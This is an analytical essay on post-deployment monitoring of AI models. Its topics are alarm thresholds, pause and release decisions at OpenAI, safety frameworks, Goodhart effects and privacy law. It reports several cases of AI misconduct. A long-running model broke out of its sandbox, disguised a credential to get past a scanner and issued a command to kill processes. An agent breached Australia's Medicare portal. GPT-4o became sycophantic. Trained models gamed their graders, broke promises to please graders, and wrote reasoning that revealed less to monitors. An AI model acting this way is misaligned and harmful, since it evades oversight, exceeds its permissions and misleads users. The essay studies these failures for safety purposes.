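A deadline is of little use unless the company also decides what happens when it passes. If the person on duty has until 6 p.m. to explain a bad result, the company should decide in advance whether the update stays up or comes down if they haven't explained it by then. This matters because unclear results are the most likely to take longer than the deadline allows.

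Finally, the company has to decide what evidence will end a restriction. It could replay 4,000 recorded questions to the repaired chatbot and lift the restriction if it finds fewer than 100 faults. The chatbot will pass about 98 times in 100 if the repair has brought the fault rate back to 2 per cent, but only about three times in 100 if the rate is still 3 per cent.

### The price of a false alarm

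To choose the trigger, the company has to compare the consequences of withdrawing a sound update with those of leaving a faulty one in place. If it is worried about a rise in the fault rate from 2 to 3 per cent, it could act at 28 faults in a weekly test or wait for 36, the ordinary and stricter alarm levels from the earlier example. If the rate did rise to 3 per cent, the company would take 1.5 weeks on average to act at the lower level and six weeks at the higher one.

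If users ask 700,000 questions about medicines a week, the rise produces 7,000 extra faulty answers. Most do no harm, and the company estimates the average harm at $10 per faulty answer, or $70,000 a week. Withdrawing a healthy update for a few days costs $30,000. The table assumes one real rise a year. Under the third rule, the company responds to 28 faults by grading another 1,000 answers from the same week, at a cost of $3,000. It withdraws the update only if it finds at least 25 faults in those too.

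| Rule | Needless withdrawals a year | Average weeks to act after a real rise | Total cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw at 28 faults | 2.6 | 1.5 | $183,000 |
| Withdraw at 36 faults | 0.04 | 6 | $421,000 |
| At 28 faults, check a second sample | 0.4 | 1.8 | $148,000 |

Withdrawing at 28 faults costs $78,000 a year in false alarms, but it is much cheaper than waiting for 36, because waiting lets a real rise do harm for an extra four and a half weeks. If a real rise came only once in ten years, waiting for 36 would be cheaper, at about $43,000 a year compared with $89,000 for withdrawing at 28. Checking a second sample would remain the cheapest, at about $33,000.

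The $10 figure is a judgement about how much harm matters. People will disagree about it, and they can do so more honestly before a launch depends on the answer. If a failure could kill somebody, the same reasoning might justify withdrawing the update after a single confirmed case.

### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

In mid-2026 OpenAI completed a full feedback loop with an unreleased model that could work alone on a problem for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when the company began limited, monitored internal use of the model.

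Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the public contest it was working on asked for entries on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the isolated environment that kept it off the internet, then submitted an entry. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it through. It disclosed this in its comments to the user and in its chain of thought.

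OpenAI's tests had not captured this behaviour. The company says that tests designed for shorter tasks may miss it, as may controls that approve or block one action at a time. Each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model further. For example, it had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to retain them. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who then decides whether the work should continue. Finally, it made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

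OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

The decision to pause was sound, and it was possible because OpenAI had kept the model's use small and watched it. The evidence for restoring access is weaker. OpenAI does not report how many replays it ran or what share of actions the monitor caught. It says the model did not always misbehave again, partly because outputs vary and partly because OpenAI could not perfectly reconstruct the original conditions. A replay in which the model behaves well does not test whether the monitor works. If OpenAI had replayed 20 serious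 incidents, and the monitor had caught all 12 in which the model misbehaved again, the 95 per cent upper bound on the monitor's miss rate for such actions would still be 22 per cent.

OpenAI also judged the severity of the misses itself. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran. OpenAI counted this as low-severity, but a reviewer who considered the command's intended effect might have disagreed.

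The good record since then depends partly on the same monitor, because a circumvention it missed might not appear in the record. OpenAI has also adjusted the safeguards to interrupt users less often, so the replay may have tested a more cautious version than the one now in use. Repeating the replay after each adjustment would show whether the safeguards still work.

Stopping the model did not undo everything it had done. OpenAI quickly closed the contest entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own record-setting entries. This did little harm, because the method was a useful discovery about training small models. If the model had published confidential data in the same way, a pause would have come too late. A company therefore also needs a plan for consequences it can't reverse.

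### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI's July account gives no preset criterion for the pause or the return. A month later, the company described a more explicit rule in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had been strengthening its controls since its agents acted against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Under the new rule, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

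The strength of this rule is that doubt is enough to pause the model, so nobody first has to prove that it is dangerous, which could take days. The rule could still be too slow. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, so an hour might pass before anyone stops the model. The long-running model needed only an hour to find its way out of its environment. Three teams also share the decision, and each might wait for another to act, so it would be safer to make one named person responsible.

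The rule covers training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of the more capable Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

The same document contains both a clear condition for lifting a restriction and a vague one. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It let each kind of work resume only when that work met new security requirements that engineers can check, such as isolation from the internet. In August, OpenAI was still holding its largest planned training run until it had "more evidence of alignment", but it did not specify how much would be enough.

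### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had warnings about an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, before releasing it in April 2025, but its decision process gave them too little weight. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

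OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update. The update generally did well in prepared tests, including tests of its behaviour, and the small group of users who received it in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but their comments were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI's hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. The company released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later described this as "the wrong call".

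The live trial was a poor way to judge the update. People often enjoy flattery, so a model can earn more approval from users by flattering them. Releasing the update to only a few users limited exposure during the trial, but it could not reveal a problem that appeared as a success in the trial's measures.

The testers' doubts also had no formal role in the decision. OpenAI had safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. It also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems.

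OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model's behaviour was not acceptable. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Measurement after release caught the problem, but only after a very large number of people had received the update.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison's blog post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* called that account "relatively thin". In its second, much franker account, OpenAI changed its decision rule, promising to block launches based on testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even when live trials look good. This is a better rule, but OpenAI did not say how strong doubts must be to block a launch or who would judge them.

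### A release stopped by two tests

In September 2026 OpenAI made the opposite choice. It cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns from internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

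Comparing a new model with its predecessor avoids the difficult task of setting an acceptable rate. But the comparison can't show whether the predecessor was safe enough. It can also allow a slow decline, because each model may be worse than the last by an amount too small to stop its release.

Researchers welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem might leave the cause in place, and asked for evidence that an improvement holds beyond those tests. Such evidence would be a sensible condition for any successor, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*,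 2026).

### Three months from breach to government

A finding may also require a company to notify someone outside it. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that on 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending.

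Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and messages that the government later released. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Agency staff did not notice the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

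The delay was 92 days. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and better monitoring might have shortened that period. Another 29 passed before it told the agency, and the last nine passed inside the Australian government. More measurement would not have shortened those last 38 days. OpenAI needed a rule for whom to tell, how soon and through which channel, and the agency needed a way to recognise an urgent message. A legal reporting deadline that runs from when a company learns of an incident would have started only when OpenAI found the breach.

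OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information. The delay was still serious because the agency did not know for 12 weeks that its portal had a weakness. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

### What company frameworks promise

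Most companies' published safety frameworks contain little about how to respond to a new risk discovered after release. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of these frameworks for SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a researcher scored every framework from 0 to 100 per cent, and two others reviewed the scores. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may"). Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

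Two of the criteria concern risks that appear after release. The first is whether a company looks for new kinds of risk, and the second is whether it revises its risk analysis when it finds one. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less on the second. Meta scored 75 per cent, mainly for committing to design new assessments for newly identified threats, and the Emirati company G42 scored 25 per cent. Cohere scored 50 per cent on the first criterion but zero on the second, so its framework describes measurement without a feedback loop.

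Companies did much better on rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50 per cent. They have thus documented more fully how they make such a decision than what would make them reconsider it. Even Meta's commitment applies only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, which might exclude a model that makes most of the steps easier.

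The scores measure documents, and a company's practice can be better or worse than its documents suggest. OpenAI scored only 10 per cent for incorporating new risks, yet in 2026 it used the long-running model's unexpected failures to develop tests and safeguards. Scoring also takes judgement, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

Some frameworks became weaker during the assessment. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework listed what monitoring after release should draw on, such as attempts at misuse and continued testing. The next version mentioned only "post-market monitoring". It also no longer stated that the company will update its safety case (its structured argument that a model is safe enough), only that it may do so if it considers this necessary. Similarly, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments.

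Later changes have been mixed. Anthropic's February 2026 version removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally, though Stelling and colleagues credit it with explaining its reasons at length. Anthropic can now revise its analysis regularly through its risk reports. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May. Its risk reports are checked every six months, which gives the company a fixed date to reconsider. In August, it announced plans to revise its separate Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment.

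### Fixed triggers or judgement

Fixed triggers protect a risk decision from pressure to release. By the time a bad result arrives, people may have spent months on the update and a competitor may be about to launch, so it is easy to find a reason to treat the result as an exception. A rule written earlier, by people who did not know which product it would stop, is harder to reinterpret. Outsiders can also check whether the company followed it.

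Many companies allow themselves exceptions to their own risk requirements. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks judge risk relative to what competitors do, so one company's lower standards can lower everyone else's. They also report the opposing argument of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. This is a real concern, but it supports common rules more than exceptions that each company sets for itself.

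Judgement is most valuable for failures that nobody foresaw. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured the long-running model's circumventions, so no threshold on those tests would have stopped the model. People paused it after seeing what it had done. Stricter thresholds on the existing tests would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update either, because its results generally looked good. A known threshold also gives a company a reason to optimise for the measure.

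Fixed triggers and judgement can work together if the triggers set the minimum response and judgement can only add to it. A manager could then stop an update that had passed every test, but could not release one that had reached a trigger until it met the conditions for lifting the restriction. Somebody outside the team that wants to launch should decide whether it has met them. OpenAI has part of this arrangement. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on severe risks, a committee of the board can review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them. But management can also decide without the advisory group.

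Letting every doubt block a release would be too restrictive. If ten testers each objected to one in 20 harmless updates, independently of one another, about 40 per cent of harmless updates would receive at least one objection. A doubt could instead lead to a short delay, after which the update goes ahead only if the company has found out what the tester noticed and judged it acceptable. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same default but gives less time to investigate. A three-day delay might not have been long enough for testers to work out what felt wrong with the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release, and releasing the update and taking it back took longer than three days.

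## How acting on a measurement can distort it

When a company retrains a model or adds a safeguard in response to a measurement, it also affects its later measurements. The figures may improve even though users are no safer, or a useful safeguard may start to look useless. This can happen because the model learns to satisfy its grader, an intervention removes the evidence that it was needed, users change what they ask, or the same conversations are used for both training and testing.

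### Training against the grader

Suppose the chatbot company rewards its model in training whenever the grader finds a warning in an answer about medicines. The model may learn to end every answer with "check with your doctor about other medicines". The grader counts this as a warning, so the measured fault rate falls, but a user on warfarin still doesn't learn that ibuprofen is dangerous for them.

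This is an example of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this distortion during training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical questions and rewarded it for each checklist item that a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, judged it to have met. Every 20 training steps, the model also answered questions from a separate set of 1,000, with checklists written by physicians. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored these answers. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini and played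 no part in the training.

Both scores rose at first. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger grader, peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and fell to about 28 per cent by step 600, by which point GPT-4o-mini's score had climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also makes mistakes, but a constant bias could not make its scores fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

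A stronger training grader reduces the problem, but it can't penalise faults that its checklist leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a model's newly credited checklist items that three outside graders all rejected. During medical training, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with a stronger one. Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

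The best available remedy is to score the model with a separate grader that is not used in training, and to stop training when that score stops rising. In the medical experiment, that would have preserved the peak of 31.2 per cent. Yang and colleagues also tried leaving out a random 30 or 50 per cent of the checklist at each step, so that the model could not rely on any one item. Leaving out half raised the average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science, although the scores still fell from their peaks. The separate grader also becomes less reliable with use, because a company that tries 50 versions of its training and keeps the one it scores highest has begun to optimise against that grader as well.

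A model may also learn to work out what graders want in general, and a second grader might not reveal this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

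A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Whether the late version kept the promise therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. This is stronger evidence than metagaming in a chain of thought, because the model's actions changed. But it comes from one training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the released o3.

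### Reasoning that becomes less informative

Training against a grader can be especially damaging when the grader reads the chain of thought. OpenAI's grader for fabricated facts, for example, relies on statements in the model's reasoning that a claim is untrue. Suppose OpenAI penalised these statements in training, and the model then omitted them in half of the cases but gave the same replies. The reported rate of fabrication would halve, but users would receive as many fabricated facts as before.

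*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists direct pressure from a monitor and training that rewards brevity among the causes of less informative reasoning. A developer can avoid the first cause by using what it finds in the chain of thought to investigate faults, and never to reward or penalize the model, but this may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), researchers trained models to write their mathematical reasoning in particular styles, without training them to conceal anything, and the reasoning then revealed less, unprompted, about what the models were doing. Their reasoning remained easier to monitor on side tasks that required a lot of it.

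*Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes training models to write more informative reasoning without using any monitor's verdicts, so that the training doesn't reward evading a particular monitor. This substantially restored the usefulness of the reasoning in models that researchers had deliberately damaged. It is less certain whether the method works as well on a large commercial model. A company can at least check whether the reasoning has become less useful by regularly giving its monitor transcripts from a model with a known fault and counting how many the monitor flags.

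### Alerts that look wrong because they worked

Suppose a monitor raises 100 alerts about users who seem likely to take a dangerous combination of medicines, and a pharmacist contacts each of them. Without the pharmacist, 40 would have come to harm. The pharmacist prevents 30 of these cases, so the records show harm after only ten alerts, and the share of correct alerts appears to be 10 per cent instead of 40 per cent. If the pharmacist had prevented 38 cases, only two alerts would look justified, and a manager might switch the monitor off because nearly all its alerts seemed to be false alarms.

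Hospitals have this problem with systems that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of a system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone. If a warning leads doctors to go beyond standard care and the patient never goes into shock, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured the effect in simulations. When alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the proportion of correct alerts appeared about 65 per cent lower than it really was, even though the model had not changed.

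Acting on a model's predictions can also make them look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, as the model predicted, so its predictions appear more accurate than before. Accuracy after deployment is therefore a poor guide to whether a system helps people.

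The most reliable remedy is to withhold the intervention from some cases at random and compare the outcomes. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) calls randomised trials the ideal way to judge models that trigger treatment. If the pharmacist ignored a random 20 of the 100 alerts, about eight of those users (40 per cent) would come to harm, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. But six of those eight would have been safe if the pharmacist had called. The estimate would still be rough, because eight cases in 20 are compatible with a true rate from 19 to 64 per cent.

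Ansari and colleagues note that withholding a system's output becomes harder to defend once clinicians rely on it as part of normal care. It would be indefensible to ignore alerts about dangerous combinations of medicines when the pharmacist had time to answer them.

 

Randomising is easier to justify when there are more alerts than staff can handle, since some have to wait anyway and a lottery is a fair way to choose. A company can also delay the intervention for a random group instead of withholding it, but this only works if early signs of harm would appear during the delay and staff could still prevent the worst harm afterwards.

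A company that deploys AI agents can sometimes learn what an alert prevented without exposing anyone to harm. After a monitor blocks an action, the company can continue a copy of the session with simulated tools. This shows what the agent would have tried next, but not how people would have responded.

Where nobody can be left without help, Ansari and colleagues estimate the prevented harm and add it back. In the pharmacist's case, 10 per cent of alerts ended in harm and the pharmacist prevented it in another 30 per cent, so the true figure is 40 per cent. The company needs evidence for the 30 per cent from elsewhere, such as an earlier trial of pharmacists' calls. Without a trial, it has to assume that it has accounted for every relevant difference between the people who got help and those who didn't, and it can't test that assumption.

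### Users who change with the system

A deployed system also changes the people it is used on and the inputs it receives. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they aim to predict. One of its examples is a bank that charges higher interest to customers it considers likely to default, which makes default more likely.

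Suppose 5 per cent of a bank's customers default when it charges nobody extra, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of actual risk through higher interest. The bank predicts 5 per cent and sees 7.5 per cent default. It retrains its model to predict 7.5 per cent and sees 8.75 per cent. The figures keep rising by smaller amounts until the bank predicts 10 per cent and 10 per cent default. Retraining now changes nothing, so the model has reached a stable point. In general, a model with settings *θ*ₛ is stable if

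*θ*ₛ = the *θ* that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)] when *Z* comes from *D*(*θ*ₛ).

Here *Z* is a case, such as a customer and whether they defaulted, ℓ is the model's error on that case, and E is the average. *D*(*θ*ₛ) is the distribution of cases that arises once the bank uses the model. A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces.

A stable model need not be a good one. The bank's predictions are perfectly calibrated at 10 per cent, but twice as many customers default as when it charged nobody extra. Its average squared error is 0.09. Predicting no risk would have cut the error to 0.05, because fewer customers would have defaulted. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the best model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the data respond mildly enough to changes in the model and the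 error measure has a suitable mathematical shape. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle.

When a model is retrained, the effects of its earlier predictions can also look like evidence that those predictions were right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model gives the patient a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer its most intensive life support below 10 per cent, so the patient doesn't receive it and dies. The next version of the model is trained on data that includes this death and others like it, and predicts even lower survival for such patients.

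Improving a chatbot may raise its overall fault rate if users come to trust it with riskier questions. Suppose 10 per cent of questions about medicines concern dangerous combinations, and the chatbot gets 10 per cent of these wrong and 1 per cent of the others. Its overall fault rate is 1.9 per cent. An update halves both rates, but users now trust the chatbot so much that dangerous combinations make up 40 per cent of their questions, and the overall rate rises to 2.3 per cent. A replay of the old conversations would have forecast 0.95 per cent.

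The company can separate the two changes by reporting the fault rate for each kind of question and how often users ask it. It should also measure again at each stage of a gradual release, since users may take weeks to change their habits. For models that a company retrains on their own results, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes methods that limit how much each new version can differ from the last. Smaller steps make it easier for the model to settle, but the company still has to check whether the version it settles on is good for users.

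### Conversations used for both training and testing

A company that finds faulty conversations in its logs will naturally use them to improve its next model. If it then draws its replay test from the same logs, the test will include conversations whose correct answers that model has already learned, and the forecast will be too favourable.

Suppose the logs contain a million answers, 1,000 of them faulty, or 100 per 100,000. The company finds 600 of the faults and trains the candidate on corrected answers. The candidate now handles those 600 conversations perfectly, but its fault rate on conversations it wasn't trained on falls by only a fifth, to 80 per 100,000. If the company replayed the full logs, it would find faults in 320 of the other 400 conversations and forecast a rate of 32 per 100,000. The actual rate on new conversations would be two and a half times that.

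Williams and colleagues do not report checking whether the conversations they replayed overlapped with OpenAI's training data, although the users had agreed to let the company improve its models with their data. Overlap probably does not explain the largest errors, because most of them remained when GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own conversations, which could not have been in its training data. Overlap could still have had a smaller effect.

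One remedy is to set aside a random group of users before anyone searches the logs for faults, and to keep their conversations out of training and work on the graders. The company should keep all of each user's conversations together because one person may ask nearly the same question many times. Yang and colleagues took a similar precaution by testing on only the 368 science questions that did not appear in their training data. Held-out conversations gradually become less useful if the company keeps adjusting the model in response to the results, so it needs to replace them.

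Fresh sampling avoids most of the problem by using only conversations that took place after the company finished collecting training data. If the company in the example above replayed both old and fresh conversations, it would find 32 faults per 100,000 in the old logs and 80 in the fresh ones. A change in users' questions could also cause such a gap, but the company could tell which explanation was right by replaying the held-out users' old conversations, which come from the same period as the training data.

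### Preparing for the last failure

One objection to tests built from past incidents is that they prepare a company only for the failure it has just had. A model can learn to pass in the tested situations and still fail in new ones. Such tests can also stop revealing failures. OpenAI introduced its difficult prompts because its earlier tests had become too easy, but GPT-5.4 already passed all the difficult prompts on non-violent wrongdoing while still helping with such wrongdoing in real use.

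Testing for a known failure is still useful, even if the test reveals nothing about new ones, because the old failure can return, as calculator hacking did with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI makes the stronger claim that improving its long-running model's performance on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. This is plausible, since those tests involved long tasks, which OpenAI's earlier tests had lacked. But the evidence is weak. OpenAI offers one sentence and no figures, and it introduced the tests along with several other safeguards, any of which could have made the model's use safer.

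A company could test the claim by holding back some of its incidents. If it had records of ten kinds of failure, it could build tests from five and improve the model until the model did well on them. It could then measure how often the other five occurred, using the same monitor and safeguards. A fall in those five would be evidence that the improvement extends beyond the failures the company trained against. If only the first five became rarer, the objection would hold for that model.

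## Privacy, access, cost and incentives

A company with sound methods for measuring its chatbot may still be unable to use them. The conversations it needs are private, other firms may hold them, and grading them costs money. The company may also prefer not to know what the conversations contain.

Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops that their centre at NIST held in April and May 2025: one for federal agencies, one for invited outside experts and a larger one for NIST's AI Consortium. They sorted what they learned into six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors (how people and the system interact), security, compliance with rules, and large-scale impacts. Threats to privacy, poor visibility, weak incentives and high costs were among the obstacles that affected all six.

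This is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how serious each obstacle is. The team counted statements and papers, and found relatively more attention to human factors in the workshops and to security in the papers. It did not measure how many firms leave a system unmonitored because of cost or privacy. The participants were anonymous, and the hosts quoted them from notes. The attendance is also unclear, since the figures for the three workshops add up to 216 but the stated total is over 250.

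### Whose conversations a company can use

Replay needs stored conversations, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Companies protect users' privacy by asking for consent, removing identifying details, deleting old records and publishing only totals. Each protection also limits what a company can measure.

OpenAI's ChatGPT study used conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT trains on users' conversations unless they opt out. Someone who has never opened the settings may therefore be in the sample without knowing that such studies exist. Because the study relied on the same permission as training, a person who objects only to training is also left out of the safety test. Separate settings would let people allow either training or safety testing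 and refuse the other.

Before the study, OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying information. But a message that mentions a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job may still identify its writer. According to one paper that Rao and colleagues reviewed, timestamps and details of an agent's activity can also identify people. Removing more detail protects people better, but it can also change how a model responds, as OpenAI suspected when its GPT-5.5 simulation produced too many fabricated facts.

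Deletion limits how far back a company can look. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. It removes an ordinary chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, unless it must keep it for legal or security reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. By default, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days. If a 30-day limit had applied to every conversation, the GPT-5.4 study would have had no sample left when the team filed its first forecasts on 6 March, because the newest GPT-5.2 conversations in it dated from 31 January. A company that deletes everything quickly also can't regrade old answers to check whether its grader has become stricter.

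OpenAI published only rates and statistical comparisons. Outsiders cannot learn anything about an individual user from a rate of 322 fabricated facts per 100,000 turns, but they also cannot use it to check the grader's labels. More detailed figures would be more useful but riskier for users' privacy, since a fault rate for questions about one rare drug might describe only a few people.

### What exclusions do to a forecast

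Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, people who had opted out, and conversations with attached files. Each exclusion probably removed a distinctive kind of use. People may choose a temporary chat for a question that embarrasses or frightens them, so a replay without those chats could be misleading about how a model answers questions about self-harm. Business and API traffic is likely to include more paid work, where a model's false claim that it finished a task can be expensive. Leaving out conversations with attached files removes cases in which the model could misquote a file.

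Suppose that 70 per cent of the medicines chatbot's answers come from conversations the company may replay, and 2 per cent of those answers are faulty. If 6 per cent of the other answers are faulty, the overall rate is

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 per cent.

A perfect replay would forecast 2 per cent, and a larger sample would only make the company more confident in the wrong figure. If the company knows nothing about the excluded answers, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.4 per cent (if none of them are faulty) to 31.4 per cent (if all of them are).

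Checking the forecast after release won't reveal this error if the company applies the same exclusions to the new conversations. The forecast and the measured rate will both be 2 per cent, while 3.2 per cent of answers across all users are faulty. The published accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts likewise applies only to the kinds of conversation that Williams and colleagues kept.

A company can learn something about excluded conversations without storing them, by grading answers as it sends them and keeping only the counts. OpenAI offers some API customers automated safety monitoring while keeping its promise not to retain their content. In a shadow test, the system could delete the message and the candidate's answer as soon as the grader labels the answer. Customers would have to agree to this, and nobody could check the labels later.

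### What data-protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for each use of personal data. One ground is consent, and another is "legitimate interest", which requires a company to weigh its purpose against the effect on the people concerned. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal commentary, notes that companies can already consider legitimate interest for developing or using AI, but that the outcome depends on the case.

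A safety replay has a fairly good claim to legitimate interest, because its purpose is to protect users, nobody receives the candidate's answers, and only totals need to leave the company. But people who typed in their symptoms expected an answer and did not expect their messages to be used in an experiment. For the medicines chatbot, legitimate interest alone would not be enough, because the GDPR generally prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies.

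In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, in a bill that is now separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 88c would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. The law firm Loyens & Loeff, in *The Digital Omnibus*, reads this as covering testing and validation as well as training. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have to show that they need the data, use as little of it as possible, and respect an unconditional right to object. A discussion paper from the Council of the EU also lists a proposed new exception for sensitive data.

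These changes are not yet law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own. The member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data, so removing names from a conversation would not necessarily take it outside the GDPR.

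The privacy group noyb objects to the clause on AI, arguing in *AI* that the member states' text would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" lawful and that its supposed safeguards only repeat duties companies already have. This is a stronger objection to training than to safety testing. A clause limited to tests whose results leave the company only as totals would provide most of what replay requires, while giving AI companies much less freedom to use people's data for other purposes.

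### Who can see what

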